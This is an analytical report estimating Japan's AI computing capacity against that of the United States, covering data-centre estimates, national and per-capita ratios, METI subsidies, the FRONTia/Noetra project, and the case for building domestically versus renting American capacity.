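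Epoch AI divides a site's total power by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overheads, which would leave 34 to 40 of the building's 48 megawatts for computers. At the density of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt), the building could hold at most 42,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the systems in the table.

KDDI's building on the Sharp site is probably far from full. In April 2024, METI approved a subsidy of up to 10.24 billion yen for KDDI's cloud project. If that is a third to a half of the project's cost, the total would be about 20 to 31 billion yen. At the price Sakura Internet paid for its last B200s, about 12 million yen each with related equipment, that would buy 1,700 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 4,000 to 6,000 H100s. KDDI may have bought more without a subsidy, and the approval came a year before it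 acquired the site.

By the same arithmetic, two other firms on METI's list could have bought only small numbers of H200s. GMO Internet Group, with a subsidy of up to 1.93 billion yen, could have bought 500 to 800. RUTILEA, which applied jointly with AI Fukushima for up to 2.56 billion yen, could have bought 700 to 1,000. GMO decided on further purchases in 2025, so its total may be higher.

Highreso (2026) lists five data centres, the newest of which opened in Ayagawa in March 2026, but gives no chip numbers. Introl's *जापान की $135B AI क्रांति*, a vendor's blog and a weak source, reports 1,600 GPUs at Highreso's Kagawa site by August 2025. It also reports about 2,000 H100s in ABCI-Q, a machine for quantum computing research.

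Adding these estimates to the 30,400 brings the domestic operators' total to about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The calculations below use this total, which excludes unannounced company clusters and university machines.

### American clouds in Japan

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud regions in Japan, and the number of GPUs in them is the largest unknown in the comparison. Japanese developers use American clouds. According to Akimoto, the first round of the GENIAC programme paid for computing only on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but that does not show where the GPUs were.

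Satellite tracking hasn't found a very large AI data centre in Japan, though one near Tokyo or Osaka would be hard to miss. The data behind Epoch AI's June 2026 chart of the largest AI data centres include sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal, the United Arab Emirates and China, but none in Japan. One of the Malaysian sites, DayOne Nusajaya, was due to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, roughly twelve times the Japanese domestic figure.

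Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites that will reach about 100 megawatts or more, so smaller sites are easy to miss. Three or four Japanese cloud sites with 40 megawatts of AI servers each could together hold 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents without appearing on any list. No public evidence confirms or rules out such sites.

### Planned capacity in Japan

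None of the following is available for use yet, except the GPUs already counted above.

| Plan | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, extension of the GB200 system | over 4,000 GPUs, 10.6 exaFLOP/s | 1,224 GPUs working, no date for the rest |
| Sakura Internet, rest of its GPU plan | about 61 of 113 billion yen still unspent | purchase of next-generation GPUs undecided |
| SoftBank, former Sharp factory | 150 MW | planned |
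| SoftBank, Tomakomai in Hokkaido | up to 1 GW | construction began in April 2025 |
| METI cloud programme, all firms | 60 exaFLOP/s in total | expected by March 2028, overlaps with the first two rows |

Baxtel's *SoftBank to roll out AI Data Center GPU Cloud platform in Japan* is the source for the two large SoftBank sites. The Tomakomai campus "could become" a one-gigawatt site. FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, is also at the planning stage.

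METI's target for the whole programme in 2028 is 60 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is about 61,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the computing capacity Colossus 2 has now.

### The largest American sites

SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX and formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 2 data center. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 946 megawatts of power. The site had no working chips in early September 2025, but by Epoch AI's schedule it reached 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, 560,000 in April 2026 and 1.1 million in July 2026. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

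Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is close behind with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, the site has 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. On 1 November 2026 the log recorded an increase of 255,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene, about six times the total capacity Japan's domestic operators are thought to have.

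Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most power (1,037 megawatts) but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because Amazon's Trainium chips deliver less peak speed per megawatt. The site cost an estimated $39.3 billion.

These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI sometimes revises them sharply. Four days before the November increase at Abilene, it corrected its figure for the site from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. In the same two weeks, it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000. Errors of that size would change the ratios below by at most a factor of two.

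### National totals

The latest possible comparison is for the end of March 2026, soon after the last dated Japanese installations. Epoch AI estimated that the world then had 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation. According to the customs data, about 72% of the capacity supplied since 2022 went to the United States, which would give it about 14.5 million. The Japanese operators had 40,000, so the ratio is about 360 to 1.

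If the American share were 54%, the lowest published figure, the American total would be 10.9 million and the ratio about 270 to 1. The ratio depends far more on the Japanese total, as the table shows.

| Assumption about Japan | H100-equivalents in Japan | United States to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic operators only | 40,000 | 360 to 1 |
| American clouds in Japan hold as much again | 80,000 | 180 to 1 |
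| Japan has a share of the non-American, non-Chinese capacity in line with its GDP (about 6%) | 220,000 | 66 to 1 |
| Japanese data centres hold as much AI capacity on average as American ones | 600,000 | 24 to 1 |

The last row, which uses the AI Index count of data centres in the two countries, is best read as a lower limit on the gap, because it would require at least 450 megawatts of AI servers in Japan that satellite tracking has not found. The third row would require 150 to 230 megawatts beyond the known systems, spread over several regions, which is believable. About 100 to 1 is a reasonable working figure for capacity by location, with limits of 24 to 1 and 360 to 1.

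The ratio by ownership is more certain, because American clouds in Japan do not affect the Japanese figure. Five American companies held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's capacity. The Japanese figure is 40,000, so the ratio is again about 350 to 1.

SoftBank's projects abroad do not change the gap much. SoftBank Group, the parent of the telecoms company, is building a 753-megawatt data centre in Milam County, Texas, and preparing an 8-gigawatt one in Ohio, both for OpenAI, according to Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026). It also plans sites in France with 5 gigawatts of grid power. SoftBank told investors that it provides the building and the power equipment, and the tenant brings the GPUs. At Abilene's density, the Texas site alone would hold more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, over twenty times the domestic Japanese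 total. These would count as American by location, use and ownership of the chips, although SoftBank would own the building.

### Largest cluster against largest cluster

For training one frontier model, the national total matters less than the largest number of chips a developer can use at once. Colossus 2 in the United States has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and CHIE-4 in Japan has 9,100, a ratio of about 120 to 1. In another Epoch AI figure, for late 2026, the largest site has about 1.5 million, which would make the ratio about 165 to 1.

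A data centre site is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and three companies share Colossus 2. A cautious comparison would use only the first 280,000 H100-equivalents, which started work there in October 2025, and would give a ratio of about 30 to 1. For any single training run, the ratio is probably between 30 and 165. Even at 30 to 1, a run that takes three months on that part of Colossus 2 would take more than seven years on CHIE-4, assuming the same efficiency.

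There is no sign that KDDI has filled its Sakai site. If it had, Japan's largest cluster would be four or five times bigger than CHIE-4.

Developers need computing for experiments as well as for the final run, so it also helps to compare individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. SoftBank had about 17,000 in all its Japanese clusters, so OpenAI was using about 100 times as much, or 75 to 130 times over the range. About half of OpenAI's computing goes to serving customers, and excluding that half reduces the ratio to about 50. Even this understates the gap, because it assumes that SB Intuitions can use every GPU SoftBank owns, but SoftBank also rents them out.

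### Per person and per unit of GDP

Total capacity matters more than the largest cluster for serving a population, and a smaller country needs less of it. The United States has about 342 million people and Japan about 123 million, a ratio of 2.8. At the working figure of 100 to 1 for total capacity, the United States has about 36 times as much capacity per person as Japan. The lower and upper limits of 24 to 1 and 360 to 1 become about 9 to 1 and 130 to 1 per person.

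The United States had about 42 H100-equivalents per thousand people in March 2026. Japan had 0.3 counting only domestic operators, and about 1.2 using the working figure.

The American economy is about seven times the size of Japan's at current exchange rates, which makes the gap in AI computing capacity per unit of GDP about 14 to 1, with lower and upper limits of 3 and 50. The yen is weak, at about 160 to the dollar, and after adjusting for price levels the American economy is only about four and a half times as large, which makes the gap 22 to 1. GPUs sell at world prices, so the 14 to 1 figure better reflects what each country can afford.

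| Ratio, United States to Japan | Working figure | Range | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total, by location | 100 | 24 to 360 | overall scale |
| Largest cluster | 120 | 30 to 165 | training one frontier model |
| Per person | 36 | 9 to 130 | serving the population |
| Per unit of GDP | 14 | 3 to 50 | investment relative to means |

Japan's smaller economy explains only part of the gap. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan has probably installed less than a tenth as much AI capacity as the United States.

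The per-person figures also need a correction that is hard to quantify, because American data centres serve users worldwide. OpenAI has around a billion users, and many of the GPUs in Texas and Virginia process requests from other countries, including Japan. The capacity available to American users is therefore less than 42 per thousand people, and the capacity available to Japanese users is more than 1.2. A Japanese company that buys access to an American model may not notice the gap unless it needs its data to stay in Japan.

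### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between the largest clusters has widened a great deal since the middle of 2025. Before that, Japan was keeping up.

| Date | Largest American site | Largest Japanese GPU cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Colossus 1, 100,000 | CHIE-2 or CHIE-3, about 2,100 | 48 to 1 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, 200,000 | ABCI 3.0, 6,100 | 33 to 1 |
| July 2025 | New Carlisle, 300,000 | CHIE-4, 9,100 | 33 to 1 |
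| November 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 | CHIE-4, 9,100 | 122 to 1 |

The American figure has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The Japanese figure more than quadrupled in nine months and then stopped growing. Once completed, SoftBank's GB200 system would be slightly larger than CHIE-4, and if it opened today, it would reduce the ratio to a little over 100.

The gap between the national totals hardly changed between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2026. AIST, SoftBank and Sakura Internet together had about 3.5 exaFLOP/s in the middle of 2024 (0.8 in the old ABCI, 0.7 at SoftBank and 2.0 at Sakura Internet). They had 14.8 a year later and 30.2 by the middle of 2026, 8.6 times the 2024 total. The American stock grew roughly tenfold over the same period, if the world's stock grew 3.3 times in the first year (its average pace since 2022) and 2.6 times in the second, while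 the American share rose from just over 60% to 72%. Including KDDI's GPUs in the Japanese total would close most of the difference between the two growth rates.

The Japanese operators' capacity grew 4.2 times in the first of the two years, from a very low base and with help from METI's first large subsidies. It only doubled in the second, when the world's stock grew 2.6 times. Much of that doubling came from CHIE-4, which opened three weeks after the end of June 2025. Measured from the end of July, the three operators' capacity grew by a little over a quarter in the following year.

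Sakura Internet's priority for the year to March 2027 is to keep its existing GPUs busy, and it will decide on the next generation after it sees how the market develops.

Meeting METI's target of 60 exaFLOP/s by March 2028 would not reverse this. The subsidised total was about 26 exaFLOP/s in March 2026, including what SoftBank and Sakura Internet had added since March 2025 but not KDDI's new site. Reaching the target would therefore mean growth of at most 2.3 times in two years. If the world's stock kept growing by 2.5 times a year, it would grow more than sixfold over the same period, and the subsidised Japanese clouds' share would fall to little more than a third of its present level.

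Private investment outside the programme could change that forecast. If SoftBank's Tomakomai site reached a full gigawatt and matched Abilene's density, it would hold close to 900,000 H100-equivalents after an allowance for cooling, more than twenty times what Japan's domestic operators have today. SoftBank has not yet reported any GPUs there.

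## The case for building large-scale AI computing in Japan

The Japanese government has already accepted much of the argument for building at scale. In 2026 it set aside ¥387.3 billion, about $2.4 billion, for the first year of FRONTia, a programme to develop Japanese general-purpose AI models for robots and factories. A new company, Noetra, will develop the models and plans to train them in a data centre with about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. The economy ministry, METI, runs the programme, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party supports it, and 44 Japanese companies and organisations have invested in Noetra.

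These supporters argue that Japan needs enough computing capacity of its own to develop and run important models without depending on a foreign company, and that it now has too little. They don't generally argue that Japan can match American capacity.

### Why supporters want the computing in Japan

The Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee writes in the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) that "Japan must not allow the foundations of AI to be controlled by other countries." The subcommittee rejects complete self-sufficiency as neither realistic nor strategic. It wants Japan to have its own capacity, and the ability to switch suppliers, in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. Elsewhere it accepts using the best foreign technology, including data centres abroad. This position is easier to defend than complete self-sufficiency, but it justifies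 less capacity, because most commercial use of AI falls outside those fields.

METI's main worry is security of supply. Japanese companies have only about 30% of the country's market for basic cloud services, according to the OECD's database entry *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026), and METI regards this as a strategic risk. GPUs that Japanese firms run in Japan would protect users if a foreign cloud company raised its prices, withdrew a service or obeyed an order from its own government. They would give less protection against a halt in chip deliveries, since Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips already in Japan would keep working, though, so the damage would build up over several years.

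Companies talk more about their data. In Noetra's joint announcement with its main investors, Junichi Miyakawa, chief executive of SoftBank Corp., said that industrial data would be a key source of competitive strength and that Japan needed a secure way to use it at home. METI fears that foreign AI will absorb the know-how of Japanese manufacturers. According to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*, a summary of a Japanese newspaper report, ten companies in METI's GENIAC programme built on existing models, and four of them chose Chinese ones.

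The fear of losing data is more justified in some cases than in others. A factory that sends its records to a model on a foreign company's servers has to trust that company with them. A developer who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a Japanese machine sends no data back, but still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

Supporters also want to reduce Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which its payments abroad for software, cloud services and other digital services exceed its earnings from them. NEDO, the public agency that funds FRONTia, argues in *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* that the deficit will grow if Japanese developers keep building their specialised models on foreign ones. A domestic model would reduce payments abroad for digital services, but Japan would have to import the GPUs to train it, which would use up some of the savings.

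The argument about skills is probably stronger. Engineers learn to run very large training jobs mainly by running them, but Japan's largest known AI cluster has only about 9,100 H100-equivalents. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by Shinya Kato of the market research firm IDC, notes that few people in Japan can build a large general-purpose model from scratch. Noetra has put some of them in charge. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, led the development of SoftBank's Sarashina models, and the head of the AI company Preferred Networks leads the joint research. Japan therefore has a team that could handle a large machine, but a failure at Noetra would waste several years of work by many of the country's best model builders.

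The largest promised benefit is to the rest of industry. Supporters think Japan can do well in "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and other machines, because its factories have decades of experience and records that AI can learn from. At the launch of FRONTia in July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that data from Japan's industrial sites could make the country more competitive (GENIAC, 2026). Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, added that Japan's ageing population, its frequent disasters and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant all produced data that other countries lacked. The government wants Japan to have more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, a market it expects to be worth ¥60 trillion.

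Noetra plans to share its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with developers and companies in Japan, so one large training run could serve many firms. But according to Kato, robot makers including Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed in the same week to building on Nvidia's open robotics models. Noetra's models will help these firms only if the models are better than the free alternatives or the firms have another reason to want a Japanese model.

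The quality of Japan's industrial data is also uncertain. *人工知能基本計画が目指す信頼できるAI* (2026), by Tanabe (田邉), an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, examines the government's claims and finds good data in medicine and research but much less that is ready for use in industry. In a survey she cites, about 75% of Japanese companies said they did not share data with other companies, compared with under 30% in the United States and Germany. Kato thinks the project depends on whether the 44 investors, many of which compete with each other, hand over their core data.

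Supporters of state funding can point to Japan's low private investment in AI. Tanabe cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.08 billion in the United States and $0.93 billion in Japan, or about 117 to 1. She concludes that some public involvement is necessary.

### From a "sense of crisis" to the AI Basic Plan

Business leaders asked for this policy early. In June 2023 Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, said the ability to develop the most advanced AI independently was indispensable. It noted that foreign models could handle Japanese but were not fully adapted to the language and culture. In October it asked the government to help secure computing capacity and prepare data, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研, 2024).

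In July 2023 Hideki Murai, who advised Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on AI, told Reuters that computing power was the government's key priority. "We feel a real sense of crisis about that," he said. The main public facility at the time was ABCI, which had not yet been upgraded.

METI's first large response was to subsidise private GPU clouds. In 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five projects under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which lets the government support the supply of products it considers critical. Sakura Internet could receive up to ¥50.1 billion, more than two-thirds of the total. The other recipients were KDDI, Highreso (up to ¥7.7 billion), RUTILEA with AI Fukushima, and GMO Internet Group.

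The subsidies helped Japanese operators multiply their capacity, but they did not produce a very large cluster. Nvidia announced that Sakura Internet intended to offer about 10,800 GPUs, and the company had installed about half that number by February 2026. The scheme paid part of the cost of clouds that firms expected to rent out, so it depended on commercial demand. A company that rents a few servers at a time has little reason to pay for a machine that can train a frontier model.

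The idea of a national project seems to have started at SoftBank. Miyakawa saw OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 and thought it was far ahead of the language models Japanese companies were developing. A few days later he raised the matter at a METI council on chips and digital industry, and his remarks eventually led to the consortium, according to HeadTopics. In autumn 2025 METI began planning to spend more than ¥1 trillion over five years.

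In December 2025 Japan's cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan. Its stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, with "trustworthy AI" as the central idea. The government promised more than ¥1 trillion for AI measures and listed computing capacity, chips, data centres, networks and stable electricity among the infrastructure it wanted to build. Tanabe thinks the plan's direction is sound but doubts that the government will act fast enough, and she criticises the plan for not settling who will prepare the data.

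The cabinet's draft budget for the fiscal year starting in April 2026 gave METI about ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI, nearly four times the previous amount, according to Hyperight's *Japan Quadruples the Budget for AI & Chips*. FRONTia's ¥387.3 billion for that year is more than five times the total METI approved for the five GPU clouds in 2024.

The government is also becoming a customer. It is testing Japanese models on a Japanese cloud for its own staff, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. Government orders could give domestic developers some steady income, but its office work would use only a small part of a machine as large as Noetra's.

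### FRONTia and Noetra

In June 2026, METI and NEDO chose Noetra and the research institute AIST to run FRONTia until March 2031. According to GENIAC, Noetra develops the models that companies will use, while AIST does longer-term research on theory and model design. The Taiwanese news report *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) lists the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo as AIST's partners, among 13 research institutions in all.

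SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda together own most of Noetra, a private company, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The other investors include Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric, Nippon Steel, Tokyo Electron, Japan's three largest banks, and two of its best-known AI developers, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Tamba, who left SoftBank to run Noetra, called the company a "last chance" for Japan in an interview (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

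Nearly all the money is public. The state pays for the GPUs and for research and development, while the 44 investors had put in only about ¥1 billion by November 2026, an average of about ¥23 million each. They also contribute engineers and have promised data, but their cash investment is tiny for companies of this size, so it's hard to see it as evidence that they expect large returns.

The ¥387.3 billion covers the first year. According to TechSpot, support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years, but the full amount is not guaranteed because the government will review it annually. Construction of the data centre should start in April 2027, and Noetra expects it to begin operating in June 2028. The Taiwanese report places it in Sakai, the city near Osaka where KDDI has its new AI data centre.

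Noetra's roadmap has three stages:

| Fiscal year (from April) | Planned model |
|---|---|
| 2026 | A reasoning model with strong Japanese that can follow instructions and serve as the basis for AI agents |
| 2028 | An "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio together |
| 2030 | "Real-world native AI" that understands space and physical properties, for use in robots and other machines |

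Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that Noetra and AIST plan to release an improved model every year, using data from manufacturers and other companies.

The ruling party's subcommittee wants METI to establish, by 2027, a model for AI agents that matches the best in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score that combines several tests. The new data centre won't open until mid-2028, so Noetra would have to train that model on capacity rented from Japanese providers. All the domestic operators together have about 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, and they have other customers. The 2027 target looks out of reach unless Noetra finds a way to train models with much less computing power than its American competitors use.

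### What 27,500 Rubin GPUs amount to

Rubin is the generation of Nvidia chips that follows Blackwell. Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would fill 382 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and use a 140-megawatt data centre, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026).

Kato gives the peak 8-bit speed of Noetra's system as at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H100-equivalents, so Noetra's system would have at least 184,000, or about 6.7 per Rubin GPU. The planned 140-megawatt power supply suggests a similar number, since it would support about 174,000 at the same number of H100-equivalents per megawatt as Stargate Abilene in Texas. Rubin chips should deliver more speed per megawatt than the older chips at Abilene, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 184,000.

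The table compares this with other systems. The last row is a projection that assumes the largest American site grows by a factor of between 2.5 and about 3.3 a year. The lower rate is the average for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, and the higher rate is the recent pace.

| | H100-equivalents | Noetra's system by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CHIE-4, Japan's largest known AI cluster | 9,100 | 20 times as large |
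| All domestic operators in Japan, 2026 | about 40,000 | 4.6 times as large |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,112,000 | 17% |
| OpenAI's total, December 2025 | 1,740,000 | 11% |
| Largest American site, June 2028 | 4.7 to 7.3 million | 2.5% to 4% |

Noetra's system would greatly increase the computing power available to Japanese developers. At 40% of peak speed, it could do about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which would take CHIE-4 about five years.

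The largest American site today is 122 times the size of Japan's largest cluster. Under the projection, it would be 26 to 40 times the size of Noetra's system when that system opens. The lower end of the range is probably more realistic, because the upper end would need more than five gigawatts at one site. Either way, the ratio would return to roughly its July 2025 level of 33 to 1.

Noetra's system alone probably wouldn't narrow the national gap. If the American stock keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, it will reach about 114 million H100-equivalents by June 2028. Japan's domestic operators would have about 224,000 if they added only Noetra's system, a ratio of about 500 to 1, compared with 360 to 1 in March 2026. If American growth slowed to a doubling each year, the ratio would be about 310 to 1. Japan would need several projects of this size to raise its national share much.

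Individual American orders are also much larger. Microsoft is building data centres with hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin systems, according to Znews, a Vietnamese news site citing Bloomberg. Even if each system is a single GPU, that would be at least seven times Noetra's order. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments alone added capacity equal to Noetra's roughly every eight days.

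### Whether the system will be outgrown before it opens

Critics can use these figures to argue that Japan is paying for a machine that will be far behind the frontier when it starts running. TechSpot expected Rubin chips to enter volume production in the second half of 2026, so the design would be nearly two years old by June 2028. The programme's funding ends in March 2031, which leaves less than three years to use the system under the programme.

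In *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a paper for a government working group, Japan's Cabinet Office and METI say AI competition is shifting from "scale", meaning ever larger models that learn from the web, to "integration", meaning models that combine factory data, control technology and knowledge of particular industries. If they are right, a developer with good data from Japanese factories could compete with far less computing than OpenAI uses.

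One weakness of this reply is that physical AI may also need a great deal of computing. Kazuo Hiyane, a research director at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, said in November 2026 that fewer than 30,000 GPUs were far from enough to develop a physical AI model with a trillion parameters. Developers also need GPUs to process video, label it with language models, generate artificial data and run simulations, and Noetra has to leave some capacity for Japanese companies that want to adapt its models (Sun 孙墨, 2026, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times). Hiyane's argument supports building more, but it also suggests that the current plan is too small for its purpose.

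A better reply is that the system can be useful without leading the world. If the aim is to keep sensitive data at home, train engineers and have a substitute if foreign services become unavailable, the size of the largest machine in Texas matters much less than whether Noetra's models are good enough for companies and ministries to choose them. A machine with 184,000 H100-equivalents could also serve many users after training is finished, and it could run into the early 2030s, since AI chips typically last three to six years. But accepting this argument means giving up the goal of matching the best models, which the ruling party's subcommittee still wants to reach by 2027.

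According to Znews, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that the system was only the starting point and that "we will build much more infrastructure in Japan." He also told the audience that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital."

Huang has a commercial interest in this argument because Nvidia sells the chips. According to Nvidia, he urged Kishida to build national "AI factories" during a visit in late 2023, and large Japanese subsidies for GPU clouds followed. The racks for Noetra would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion before other equipment, based on industry price estimates that TechSpot cites. Huang's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Keidanren and Murai had both called for more computing months before his visit. But Nvidia would benefit from further building whether or not a larger system is the best use of Japan's money.

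### The rising cost

Báo Mới, a Vietnamese news site, reports that Noetra's project will probably cost ¥1.8 trillion through fiscal 2030, up from ¥1 trillion, because memory and other GPU components have become more expensive and the yen has fallen. Sun, who cites the same reporting by Nikkei Asia, adds that purchase costs are likely to keep rising. At about 160 yen to the dollar, the ¥1.8 trillion, which includes research, is about $11 billion over five years, or roughly a third of the estimated capital cost of Stargate Abilene.

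The government could pay the difference, buy fewer GPUs or wait. If it kept to ¥1 trillion and cut everything in proportion, Noetra could buy about 15,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be more than ten times the size of CHIE-4, but the largest American site would then be about 47 times as large as Noetra's, even at the slower growth rate.

Finding more money has become harder. In November 2026 shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply, and the Nikkei average lost more than 5% in one day. An official told Reuters that tax revenue could fall short if the decline continued, according to The Standard's *Japan to tap proceeds from BOJ asset sales*. Takaichi wants to support strategic investment with proceeds from the Bank of Japan's sales of exchange-traded funds, which the bank is raising from ¥330 billion to ¥860 billion a year. Noetra's extra ¥800 billion,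 spread over five years, would equal almost a third of that increase, and the money is also sought for other projects.

Takaichi's government still supports AI investment. In November it included physical AI and data centres among 28 priority areas for public and private investment, and it aims to finish an implementation plan by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Japan identifies 28 investment areas worth over ¥370 trillion*. The government expects about ¥10.5 trillion of investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040. Most of that would have to come from companies, which so far have put about ¥1 billion into Noetra.

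## The case for relying on American capacity

Hiroki Sugita, a professor at Meiji University and former chief editorial writer at the news agency Kyodo, thinks Japan has already lost. In *Has Japan already capitulated in the great global AI race?* (2025), he wants Japan to concentrate on using American companies' AI and to get as much benefit from it as possible, though he concedes that this "will further subordinate it to the US".

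### The spending gap

Sugita quotes an unnamed Japanese IT executive who says that Japan invests a tenth or a hundredth as much in research and development as the United States or China, and therefore has no chance of winning. For private AI investment in 2024, the hundredth was the closer figure, as the United States invested 117 times as much as Japan. The gap in hardware is also growing, since Epoch AI finds that the five largest American owners of AI computing capacity increased their share of the world total through 2025.

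American companies can match the Japanese state's spending inside Japan. Microsoft plans to invest ¥1.6 trillion in the country between 2026 and 2029, while FRONTia, the national programme, may receive up to ¥1 trillion over five years.

Sugita adds that Japan is short of data because only about 120 million people speak Japanese, compared with 1.5 billion for English and 1.4 billion for Chinese. This argument is weaker because Japanese developers can also train on English text.

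The spending gap is a strong argument against trying to match the best American models, but a much weaker one against a smaller aim, such as building a good model for Japanese factories.

### Renting GPUs and owning them

GPUs lose value quickly. An H100 cost about $34,000 in 2022. Noetra, the company developing FRONTia's models, plans to use Rubin racks. Industry price estimates for these racks come to $69,000 to $98,000 per GPU, and each GPU has the peak speed of about 6.7 H100s. A buyer in 2026 pays roughly $10,000 to $15,000 for the speed of one H100, or 57% to 70% less than four years earlier. An old H100 still works as well as when it was new, but its owner has to compete with operators who paid less for the same speed.

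The cloud company includes this loss in the rent, but the customer pays only for the months it needs and can move to newer chips when they arrive.

Sakura Internet paid about ¥12 million for each of its latest B200 GPUs, including related equipment. Over four years of constant use, that is about ¥340 an hour per GPU before electricity and staff. If a cloud company charged ¥1,000 an hour per GPU, a developer who needed 480 GPUs for three months would pay about ¥1.05 billion in rent, against ¥5.8 billion to buy them. After about 16 months of constant use, the rent would equal the purchase price.

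By this arithmetic, Noetra is right to want its own machine if it keeps the GPUs busy for most of their life. Most Japanese companies need GPUs only now and then, so they should rent. The fall in chip prices is a reason to rent but gives them little reason to choose an American provider over a Japanese one, since they could rent from Sakura Internet or SoftBank as easily as from Amazon.

### Where Japan lags in using AI

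A country can gain from AI without building it, if its people and companies use it well. Japan has a lot of room to improve. According to the 2025 white paper on information and communications from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which Sugita cites, 26.7% of people in Japan reported using AI, compared with 59.2% in Germany, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China.

Sugita also writes that Japanese companies mostly hoped AI would cut costs and ease labour shortages, while American and Chinese executives saw it as a way to expand their business. More GPUs in Japan would not change what Japanese companies expect from AI.

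Microsoft gives a more flattering picture. It reports that nearly one in five working-age Japanese people uses generative AI, slightly more than the worldwide average of one in six. It also says 94% of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index use its Copilot assistant, although a company with 50,000 staff would presumably count even if only a few hundred of them used it. These figures don't contradict the white paper's, because the two sources measure use differently and Japan could be ahead of the world average but still far behind the other three countries in the white paper.

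### American investment in Japan

A Japanese company can send its requests to an American model running in Texas, without any American hardware in Japan. It can also train a Japanese model on American-owned GPUs, as developers did in the first round of the GENIAC programme. GPUs in Japan matter mainly to customers who have to keep their data in the country, and to anyone who counts national capacity by location.

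The table lists what American companies and their partners have announced. The last three projects are not open yet.

| Company | Sum | Period | Capacity disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | ¥1.51 trillion, then ¥2.26 trillion | 2011 to 2022, then to 2027 | none |
| Microsoft | $2.9 billion, then $10 billion | announced April 2024, then 2026 to 2029 | none |
| Oracle | more than $8 billion | ten years from April 2024 | none |
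| Google | $730 million | to 2024 | none |
| Anthropic with NTT Data | up to ¥1 trillion for construction | partly open from 2028, no contract yet | up to 500 MW |
| Dell, Apollo and JERA | $15 billion | from about 2028 | 400 MW |
| AirTrunk | about ¥3 trillion | first sites from 2029 | about 900 MW |

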